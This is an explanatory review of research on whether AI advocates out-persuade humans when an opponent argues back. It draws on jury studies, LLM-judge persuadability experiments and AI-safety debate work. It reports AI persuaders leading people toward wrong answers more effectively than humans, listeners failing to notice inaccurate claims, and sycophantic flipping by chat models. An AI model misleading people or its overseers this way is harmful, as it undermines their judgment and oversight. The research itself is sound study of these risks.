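# Measuring whether AI advocates out-persuade humans when an opponent argues back: lessons from jury research

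## Persuading someone who hears both sides

Research on AI persuasion measures how well AI systems can change what people believe or do. Most studies pair one persuader with one listener. In courts and formal debates, two people argue for opposite conclusions and someone else chooses between them. An AI system might be more persuasive than a person in conversation but no better at arguing in these settings. Jury researchers have studied rival advocates since at least the 1950s, and their methods offer a way to test this.

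Suppose a homeowner sues a roofer over a leak. The homeowner's lawyer shows the jury photographs of a gap in the tiles and argues that the roofer left it there. The roofer's lawyer replies that the photographs were taken the week after a storm, and that the homeowner had turned down a free inspection. Six jurors, who had not heard of either party before the trial, must decide whether the roofer has to pay.

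The two lawyers are the advocates. Each argues for one side because that is their job, whatever they privately believe. The jurors are the decision-maker. In other cases, the decision-maker is a judge, an arbitrator or a language model. A contested setting is one in which two advocates argue for opposite conclusions before a separate decision-maker.

Without the roofer's lawyer, the setting is one-sided, because a persuader addresses a listener and nobody is assigned to argue the other side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found that AI systems moved opinions more than elite competitive debaters did. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the persuader's success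 as the shift between the two ratings, compared with the shift after a non-political chat.

In an in-between case, the opponent is also the person to be persuaded. If the homeowner's lawyer calls the roofer to talk him into settling, the roofer knows about the storm and has every reason to bring it up. But no third person is listening, and the lawyer succeeds only if the roofer gives in. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants initially opposed the stance they were about to hear defended, and they could argue back. Their situation was close to the roofer's, except that they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

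### Why a result from one setting may not hold in another

An opponent has a motive to catch a persuader's false claims and a turn in which to correct them. Listeners on their own seem to be bad at noticing such claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. How much an opponent helps depends on how many claims there are to check. The AI systems in that study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so an opponent with time to answer five would leave about 32 unanswered.

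Omissions may matter more than errors. The homeowner's lawyer can win the one-sided version of the case without saying anything false, by not mentioning the storm. The two advocates also compete for the listener's attention. A long, dense case might leave less attention for the other side's, or its best point might get lost in the detail while the opponent repeats one memorable fact. It is hard to predict which would happen, so a persuader's advantage in conversation could shrink, vanish or grow once an opponent joins.

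The jurors in the roofing case have no earlier opinion to shift, so comparing opinions before and after does not capture persuasion. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) makes this point about courts generally, and describes persuasion there as a tendency to side with certain advocates or arguments whatever the merits of the case.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that results differ between the contested and one-sided settings, because it tested the same cases in both. The cases were 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations decided the cases. In the contested version, each configuration read one argument from each side, written by two different advocates. In the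 one-sided version, it first decided the case on the facts alone and then read only an argument for the opposite result.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model set to reason as little as possible, seemed the hardest of all to sway when it read both sides. On average, the more successful advocate in a pairing won only 58 or 59 percent of the time. But when it read only one side, it abandoned its first decision in 82 percent of trials. The much larger GPT-5.1, on a low reasoning setting, seemed slightly easier to sway when it read both sides, at 61 or 62 percent, but it changed its first decision in only 19 percent of the one-sided trials.

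Suttle and Lillis explain the reversal by noting that a stronger argument can only persuade a decision-maker able to recognise it as stronger. A decision-maker without this ability will choose more or less at random between two arguments and accept almost any argument it reads alone. A further check fits this explanation, since GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials when they reversed the order in which the parties appeared.

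A one-sided conversation can also encourage agreement for reasons that have little to do with the argument. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed its decision in 29 percent of trials when it was given the opposing argument in a fresh prompt (with its reasoning mode off). It changed its decision in 88 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, and note that when two advocates oppose each other, there is no single user to agree with.

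These decision-makers were language models, and human jurors may behave quite differently. Only the rankings can be compared across the two settings, because one percentage measures how often an advocate beats a rival and the other measures how often a verdict flips. Still, the ranking reversed even though the arguments stayed the same, which is a good reason not to infer courtroom performance from performance in chat.

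### How researchers study juries

Much of what researchers know about juries comes from mock trials, in which participants, called mock jurors, read, listen to or watch trial materials and return a verdict. Researchers often have little legal alternative. In Scotland, for example, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 prohibits them from asking real jurors what they said during deliberation. For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, a team therefore showed 64 mock juries a video of a staged rape or assault trial and had them deliberate for up to 90 minutes. The study had 969 participants, and the Scottish Government describes it as the largest of its kind in the UK.

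The main strength of a mock trial is that researchers can control what jurors see and hear. The Scottish team varied the number of verdicts open to the jury. Another team could vary the closing speech and keep the witnesses, evidence and judge's instructions the same. If researchers randomly assign enough jurors to each version, they can attribute a difference in verdicts to the speech.

Mock trials are less realistic than real ones. The materials are generally fictional and, as the Scottish Government acknowledges, much shorter than a real trial, and nobody goes to prison. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*, in Scottish Legal News, reported on work at University College London that drew on research casting serious doubt on mock juries as a stand-in for real ones. The shorter length is a particular worry when comparing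 advocates, because a twenty-minute video will not reveal a skill that takes three days of testimony to show. The difference between two versions of a mock trial probably carries over to real courts better than the conviction rate in either, but that is also an assumption.

Surveys of real trials have less control than experiments, but the stakes are real. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, used questionnaires that judges, lawyers and jurors had filled in after felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Before the jury came back, the judge wrote down the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in over 70 percent of more than 300 trials, a rate similar to the one Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* for trials in the 1950s. When they disagreed, it was usually the jury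 that wanted to acquit.

The judge's verdict in such a survey is hypothetical, and the judge might have decided differently with a defendant's freedom at stake. A more serious problem for studying advocates is that the judge and jury heard the same two lawyers, so a case in which one lawyer persuaded both would have been recorded as agreement. Kalven and Zeisel listed unequal lawyers among the minor reasons why judges and juries disagreed, but this doesn't show that lawyers matter little.

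Comparing lawyers' win rates does not solve this, because clients and lawyers choose each other, and a lawyer with a good record may have taken winnable cases. Researchers need a court that assigns lawyers at random, and Philadelphia came close. From April 1993, every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer went to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, treated this as a natural experiment and followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

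Many defendants changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2 percent of the defendants originally assigned to them and 15.5 percent of the rest, a difference of about 44 percentage points. Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by original assignment, which was random, and then scaled up the difference in outcomes to account for defendants who changed lawyers. In the appointed-lawyer group, 26.2 percent of defendants received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent in the public-defender group. Dividing that 6.7-point gap by 0.44 implies that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points. After adjusting for criminal history, charges and other factors, they estimated a reduction of 16 points, or 62 percent.

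Anderson and Heaton also estimated that public defenders lowered the murder conviction rate by 19 percent. This estimate is less certain, because without the adjustments it was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Philadelphia may also be an extreme case. Public defenders there shortened average sentences by 31 percent, compared with 16 percent in a study of federal courts that they cite.

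None of this isolates the effect of arguing. The public defenders were salaried and worked in teams of two with investigators, while the appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation. Clients of public defenders were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton could not separate the effect of better bargaining from that of better work at trial. An experiment in which a human and an AI system each argue a case from the same file tests a much narrower skill.

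### Debate and consultancy

Contested settings also matter to AI safety researchers because people may soon have to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained to win. In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The human learns relevant facts without having known to ask about them. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper presents as something to test.

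Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of two answers and the decision-maker can ask questions but hears from no opponent. The expert argues for the right answer only half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with questions about short stories that the decision-makers had not read. In 91 percent of the debates, the decision-maker began within five points of even odds, so there was little prior opinion to shift. When the experts were human, decision-makers chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. When the expert was GPT-4, accuracy did not differ between the two methods. The study measured whether decision-makers got the answer right, whereas a lawyer's client cares only about who wins.

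### The claim that an AI could argue before the Supreme Court

In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky claimed that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average advocate at the United States Supreme Court. He had argued *Williams v. Reed* there in October 2024. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the key precedents and a few tips on style, and asked it to answer the questions the Justices had asked him. He then used a synthetic voice to read the answers and spliced them into the Court's recording. He judged the result outstanding, with several clever arguments that had not occurred to him, though Claude missed the point of a few questions.

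As a test of advocacy, this leaves out most of what makes a setting contested. The Justices had been reacting to Unikowsky's answers, so none of them could press Claude on a weak one, and he dropped a couple of questions that made no sense after what Claude had said. Ho and Martin (2026) point out in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the audio needed substantial editing. Opposing counsel never replied to Claude's version of the argument, and nobody voted on it. The only assessment came from the man who had set up the comparison. The recording is decent evidence that a 2025 model could give fluent and relevant answers to hard legal questions, but it doesn't show whether those answers would have won any more votes.

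The decision-maker's role is also changing. The American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which, according to Suttle, an AI system leads and a human reviews its output.

Unikowsky expects AI advocates to make courts fairer. If one lawyer would have rated seven out of ten and the other four, and AI raises both to eight, the better legal position should win more often. This forecast applies to courts where both sides have AI, but he expects the earliest users to be mostly people with weak lawyers or none. Until their opponents also use AI, an AI advocate would often face a human one.

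## Defining an AI advocate's advantage over a human one

A client choosing between an AI advocate and a human one wants to know how much the choice would change the chance of winning. Researchers might answer with any of three numbers, which may differ.

The one-sided difference in attitude change is how much further an AI moves listeners than a human does when nobody argues the other side. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on the 0 to 100 scale, relative to the control chat, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. A charity deciding who should talk to potential supporters could use that figure almost directly, but a litigant could not, because a shift in opinion may leave the verdict unchanged. A juror who goes from 20 to 25 still votes the same way, while one who goes from 48 to 53 changes sides. In the same study, 48 percent of listeners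 who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. This measure is closer to a verdict, but these listeners still heard only one advocate.

The head-to-head win rate is how often the AI wins when it argues against a human. A tournament organiser would want to know this rate because it shows which is the better advocate before a particular decision-maker.

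The contested advantage is how much more often a side wins when an AI argues it than when a human does, with the case and the opponent held fixed. It comes closest to what a client choosing between them needs to know, since the client can't change the facts or the other side's lawyer. If the other side sends an unprepared trainee, for example, the AI and the human might each win 95 percent of the time. Hiring the AI would then not improve the client's chances, even if the AI would usually beat the human when the two argued against each other.

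### Why the advocates have to swap sides

News stories about AI advocates tend to cover a single case. In June 2026, Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) reported that Garfield AI had beaten a solicitor and a barrister in open court. Two years earlier, a human lawyer defeated an opponent who relied mainly on an AI tool in a Sydney mock trial about a driver accused of using a mobile phone, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Beats AI In Mock Trial Experiment* (2024). In both cases, the winner may simply have had the better side.

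Suppose an AI prosecutes a burglary case against a human defender in front of many mock juries, and the prosecution wins 70 percent of the time. To find out how much of this is due to the evidence, the researchers run the same case again with the advocates' roles switched, which is called a side swap. The human prosecutes, the AI defends, and the prosecution wins 50 percent of the time.

The AI won 70 percent of its trials as prosecutor and 50 percent as defender, so its overall win rate is 60 percent. The prosecution also won 60 percent on average, so the case favours the prosecution 60 to 40. The two figures match only because the AI won exactly half of its trials as defender. If the human prosecutor had won 60 percent of those trials, the AI's win rate would be 55 percent and the case would favour the prosecution 65 to 35.

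Measuring contested advantage also requires trials in which humans argue both sides. If the prosecution wins 60 percent of those trials, an AI prosecutor adds 10 points against the same human defender, and an AI defender also adds 10 points by raising the acquittal rate from 40 to 50 percent. But if the prosecution wins only 52 percent, the AI adds 18 points as prosecutor and 2 as defender.

The average is 10 points either way because the result with two humans cancels out. Swapping sides is therefore enough to measure the average contested advantage, which equals the AI's win rate minus 50 percent. This holds only if the human opponent is as good as the human the AI replaces. A client with only one side to argue still needs the trials with two humans.

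In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. Some answers were easier to defend than others, so each pair of models argued both sides of the questions and the researchers averaged the results. The language models that judged the debates had strong biases towards one position in the speaking order, so the researchers showed them each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

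Swapping roles cleanly is harder when advocates write their own case. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, tested DeepDebater, an AI system, in 20 rounds of American policy debate against material that humans had written beforehand. It won 8 of the 10 rounds in which it proposed a plan and 9 of the 10 in which it attacked one, or 85 percent overall. The proposing side won 45 percent of all rounds, so neither role looks much easier. But the proposing team chooses its own plan, so exchanging roles also changed what the teams debated. DeepDebater may have won partly by picking plans that were easy to defend.

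### Separating skill from truth

In some disputes, the researchers know the right answer and the decision-maker does not. This was true of Khan and colleagues' debates, where only the debaters could read the story. Researchers can then ask how much an advocate gains from skill and how much from being right.

Suppose an AI arguing against a human wins 85 percent of the time when it argues the true side and 40 percent when it argues the false side. If it argues each side equally often, its overall win rate is 62.5 percent. An AI that won 65 percent of the time on the true side and 60 percent on the false side would have the same overall win rate. A client might not care which AI they hired, but the true side would win 72.5 percent of the time with the first AI and only 52.5 percent with the second, which is barely better than chance.

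A simple model separates the two influences:

logit P(true side wins) = t + d·x

Here x is +1 if the AI holds the true side and −1 if the human does. The truth advantage, t, is how much being right helps when the advocates are equally skilled. The skill effect, d, is how much the AI gains regardless of which side is right. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 85 percent means odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, which gives a logit of about 1.73. For 60 percent, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the logit is about 0.41.

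The two results therefore give two equations, t + d = 1.73 and t − d = 0.41. Solving them gives t of about 1.07 and d of about 0.66. In percentages, the true side would win about 74 percent of the time between equally skilled advocates, and the AI would win about 66 percent of the time if being right made no difference. For the AI that won 65 percent when right and 60 percent when wrong, t is only 0.11 and d is 0.51.

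If d is larger than t, the AI wins more often than it loses even when it is wrong, which is the outcome that oversight by debate has to avoid.

The model uses log odds because percentages cannot exceed 100. An advocate can raise a side's chances by ten points from 50 percent, but not from 95. Chess statisticians use the same equation. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a standard model in which a player's log odds of winning depend on the difference in strength between the players, plus a bonus for playing white or minus the same amount for playing black. In a debate, holding the true side is like playing white. A skill effect of 0.66 equals about 115 points on the chess rating scale.

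### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that there is a right answer and that the researchers know it. When lawyers reasonably disagree about who should win, t can instead stand for how far the case leans towards one party, such as the prosecution, but t is then unrelated to truth.

It also assumes that being right helps by the same amount whoever is arguing. Two results are not enough to test this, because some values of t and d will always fit them exactly. Researchers can test it by adding trials between two humans and trials between two copies of the AI. Skill cancels out in both, so in the example the true side should win about 74 percent of each. If the true side won 70 percent between humans and 85 percent between AIs, being right would matter more when AIs argue.

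There is some reason to expect the advantage of having the better side to grow with skill. Khan and colleagues rated each debater separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and the gap was wider for those who were more persuasive overall. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same two ratings and also found an advantage for the correct answer with every debater. The evidence from chess is weaker. In 11,802 tournament games that didn't end in a draw, Glickman found at most a slight rise in white's advantage as the players got stronger.

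Giving each advocate two ratings is a sensible remedy when there is enough data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the equivalent for sport, treating the same team as separate competitors at home and away.

A high truth advantage might also come from an AI that argues badly for things it believes are false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models persuade better when their assigned side matches their own beliefs. If such a model usually believes the truth, the true side will win more often even if the decision-maker cannot tell good arguments from bad. Trials between two humans help here too, at least if the humans are lawyers or debaters used to arguing whichever side they get.

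Combining cases with different truth advantages can distort the estimates of both the skill effect and the truth advantage. Suppose the skill effect is exactly 1 in every case, but the truth advantage is 0 in half of them and 3 in the other half. On average, the true side would win about 86 percent of the time when the AI argues it and 57 percent when the human does. Putting those averages into the formula gives a skill effect of 0.74 instead of 1, and a truth advantage of 1.04 instead of the average of 1.5. Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate truth advantage, t, for each case.

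Both numbers depend on who decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent but brought no comparable gain for weaker language models in most settings. An AI's skill effect before one decision-maker is therefore a poor guide to its effect before another.

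### Persuadability

The same trials can also reveal something about the decision-maker. If one advocate keeps beating another on the same mix of cases, the verdicts must depend partly on who is arguing. Suttle and Lillis call this persuadability, and for a given pair of advocates they define it as

|m1 − m2| / 2n

where m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 120 of 200 trials and the other wins 80, persuadability is 40 divided by 400, or 0.10. This is the distance between the stronger advocate's win rate, 60 percent, and an even split. The lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 0.5, at which one advocate always wins. To get a single score for a decision-maker who hears several advocates, Suttle and Lillis average over all the pairs, giving more weight to pairs with more trials.

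A score of 0 would not be ideal, since courts hear both parties because an argument might change the judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis do not claim that any particular level of persuadability is correct. A high score is also a problem because, as Suttle points out, a highly persuadable decision-maker favours litigants who can afford the best advocate.

Suttle and Lillis chose split appeals, five from each jurisdiction, because they wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree. The four advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which earlier tests had suggested were unequally persuasive. For each party in every case, each model wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five from the facts plus a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. This produced 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each.

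For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and drew one argument for each party, always from different advocates. All 20 model configurations then decided the case on the same pair of arguments, making 24,000 decisions in total. The random draws serve the same purpose as having advocates swap sides, because over many trials each advocate gets the stronger side about as often as its rivals do.

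Every configuration was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate in a pairing won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on which model was deciding. In the most unequal pairing, GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 won about 63 percent of trials before the least persuadable model and over 90 percent before the most persuadable, a version of DeepSeek.

The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so chance alone pushes the score above 0. A decision-maker who tossed a coin in 100 trials for each pair, roughly the number in this study, would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest average score that Suttle and Lillis recorded was 0.08, and their statistical tests ruled out chance for every configuration. Small differences between models are less certain. For example, models often scored differently when set to reason for longer, but the difference was statistically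 significant in only one comparison.

### What made the stronger advocate win

An advocate might win by making better legal points or by presenting the same points more fluently. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other after only one had read the summary of the real lawyers' arguments. They did the same with GPT-5.1, and four models judged both contests. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though only one result, a 68 percent win rate, was statistically significant on its own. The summary seemed to help GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, which is what we would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing good points.

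Persuadability also tended to be highest in the American cases and lowest in the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis assume that language models know more American law. If so, the models may be better at recognising a strong American argument. But the difference in persuadability was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Legal content seems to matter, but we can't tell from the study how much of the advantage it accounts for.

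The number of arguments had no consistent effect. The Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair were written for the same party in the same case. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges had. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although it consistently did worst before the model judges. GPT-4o may therefore have done badly partly because of features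 that matter to language models but not to lawyers.

All four advocates were AI systems, so the study does not measure an AI's advantage over a human. The advocates also wrote without seeing the other side's argument and had no chance to reply. An evaluation could still use the same method by adding human advocates to the pool and comparing how often each advocate wins.

### Telling a guess from an independent judgment

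The main flaw in the measure is that two different kinds of decision-maker can both score close to 0. One studies the case, reaches a firm view and keeps it whoever is arguing. Each advocate argues the favoured side half the time, so each wins half the trials. The other guesses, which also gives each advocate half the wins. Suttle and Lillis recognised this problem and ran three checks.

The first check was whether each model clearly preferred one party in a given case. A model with its own view of the law, unlike one that guesses, should favour the same party repeatedly. The second check reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The order has no legal significance, so the verdict should not change with it. The last check was the one-sided version of the experiment.

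The table compares five of the 20 configurations. The win rates and preferences come from trials in which the advocates had read only the facts.

| Decision-maker | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Cases with a clear preference | Verdicts that changed with the order | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 13 of 15 | 18% | 11% |
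| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 62% | 13 of 15 | 14% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 11 of 15 | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 8 of 15 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 10 of 15 | 16% | 76% |

The first four models look almost equally hard to persuade when they read both sides. The other columns suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 usually had a view of their own, while GPT-5-nano was often guessing. Five of GPT-5-nano's eight clear preferences were for the party listed second, which had always lost the real appeal. Mistral Small falls in between. DeepSeek-chat could apparently tell the arguments apart, since its verdicts were fairly stable when the order changed and it sided with the stronger advocate more often than the others did. Its weakness was that it was persuaded by most arguments it read alone.

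Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11 and 58 percent of verdicts in each of the 20 configurations. Eight configurations had a consistent bias, three towards the party listed first and five towards the party listed second. In the other 12, verdicts changed without favouring either position overall.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, because language models can give different answers to an identical prompt. When GPT-5.1 had no arguments to read, it gave its most common answer 89 percent of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would therefore disagree in at least 11 percent of trials, and possibly in as many as 20 percent. The 14 percent in the table falls within that range. For GPT-5-nano, the equivalent range is 28 to 40 percent, well below its 58 percent. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters beyond ordinary inconsistency for almost all the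 models, but the evidence for this is much weaker for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5-nano, where it is good. Running each prompt twice, unchanged, would give a better baseline.

Researchers can adapt these checks for human mock jurors. A juror who has already decided a case cannot hear it again in a different order without being influenced by the first hearing, so different groups would have to hear the two orders. Researchers could also include a few trials in which one advocate makes an argument that is plainly irrelevant to the case. Jurors who side with that advocate as often as with a competent one are not weighing the arguments, so their verdicts cannot show which advocate is better.

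## What existing comparisons of AI and human persuaders tested

No published study yet seems to measure a current AI model's advantage over skilled human advocates when an opponent argues back. Most comparisons of AI and human persuaders either have no opponent or make the opponent the person to be persuaded. The few with both an opponent and a separate audience used older systems or had an AI pick the winner.

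### Conversations with no opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues' one-sided study is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy questions. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

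The human persuaders ranged from amateurs to world champions. A group of 132 ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI systems moved them 8.2 points more. The researchers also invited the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament they had held for 1,154 people before the first experiment, and the AI systems beat this group by 5.6 points. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy questions, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a £1,000 prize for the most persuasive. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points, and no individual human in any group was reliably better than the AI average.

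Next, to help the humans catch up, the researchers invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, and 43 came. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI systems were still 4.1 points ahead.

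In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one claim a particular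 listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI systems made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters also persuaded people in some other way.

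The chat format may also have slowed the debaters, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A lawyer has days to write a brief and often has the same page limit as the other side. An AI might still fit more into those pages, but it would lose the advantage of writing five times as much as its rival.

### Professional fundraisers and real money

Debaters practise winning over judges, so they may not be the best people to change a stranger's mind in private. For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI systems beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

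In the fourth experiment, listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm about Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

A donation resembles a verdict more than a rating does, because the listener has to commit to something. But the stake was only a pound, and nobody argued for keeping the money or giving it to a different charity.

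In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their opinions, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems' lead was now 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

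In a short trial, jurors vote soon after the closing speeches, so the immediate effect matters most. In a trial that lasts weeks, it would help to know how much of an opening speech's effect lasts until the vote. We can't learn this from the follow-up, because no one took measurements between the end of the conversation and several months later.

For a litigant, the lack of an opponent is a bigger gap. The AI systems had to answer a listener's doubts, but they never had to rebut a case that someone else had prepared, which is a large part of an advocate's job. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, fast messages may have left listeners less opportunity to think of counterarguments, but an opponent would supply them. The 4.6-point lead therefore doesn't show whether AI would out-persuade humans when an opponent argues back.

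### Paying both the persuader and the listener

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions that, unlike the policy questions, had right answers. They included general knowledge and forecasting questions. (Other papers often cite this study under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author.) Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) or another participant in the study. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker picked the assigned answer, and quiz takers earned one for being correct.

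Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to promote 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a human. The rates for Claude and humans were 88.6 and 85.1 percent when the assigned answer was right, and 45.7 and 35.4 percent when it was wrong.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and 10 when it misled people toward wrong ones. Part of this difference comes from the percentage scale, because humans arguing for right answers already succeeded 85 percent of the time, which left little room to do better. On the log-odds scale from the previous section, Claude's lead was about 0.31 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Claude seems to have been somewhat more persuasive than these humans in both cases.

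This setting was still one-sided. The quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful, but nobody argued for the other answer. If a second persuader had done so, every quiz taker would have heard a case for the truth, and the 10-point lead for wrong answers might have shrunk.

The human persuaders were also ordinary participants with a financial incentive. Claude's persuasiveness declined over the ten questions, while theirs did not. This decline could matter in a trial, where jurors hear the same advocate for days.

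Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this idea with newer models and found little support for it. Their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI systems' lead.

### When the listener argues back

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the person being persuaded was also the opponent. Each of the 900 US participants debated one question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant, with four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The human opponents had no special training and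 received a flat fee.

Without any information about the participant, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 22 percent higher with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 16 percent lower to 77 percent higher. When GPT-4 knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds were 81 percent higher than with a human who had no such information. When GPT-4 with this information and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1).

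The 64 percent figure compares how far GPT-4 shifted its opponents' views with how far humans shifted the views of other opponents. It is not a win rate, because nobody judged who won the debates.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding. Correcting a calculation error raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The personal information may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it.

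Arguing for a side also seems to have made participants more attached to it. In every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had personal information, they tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Persuaders therefore had to overcome an effect of the experiment itself. Jurors do not have to defend a position while the lawyers are speaking, so they might be easier to persuade than these participants.

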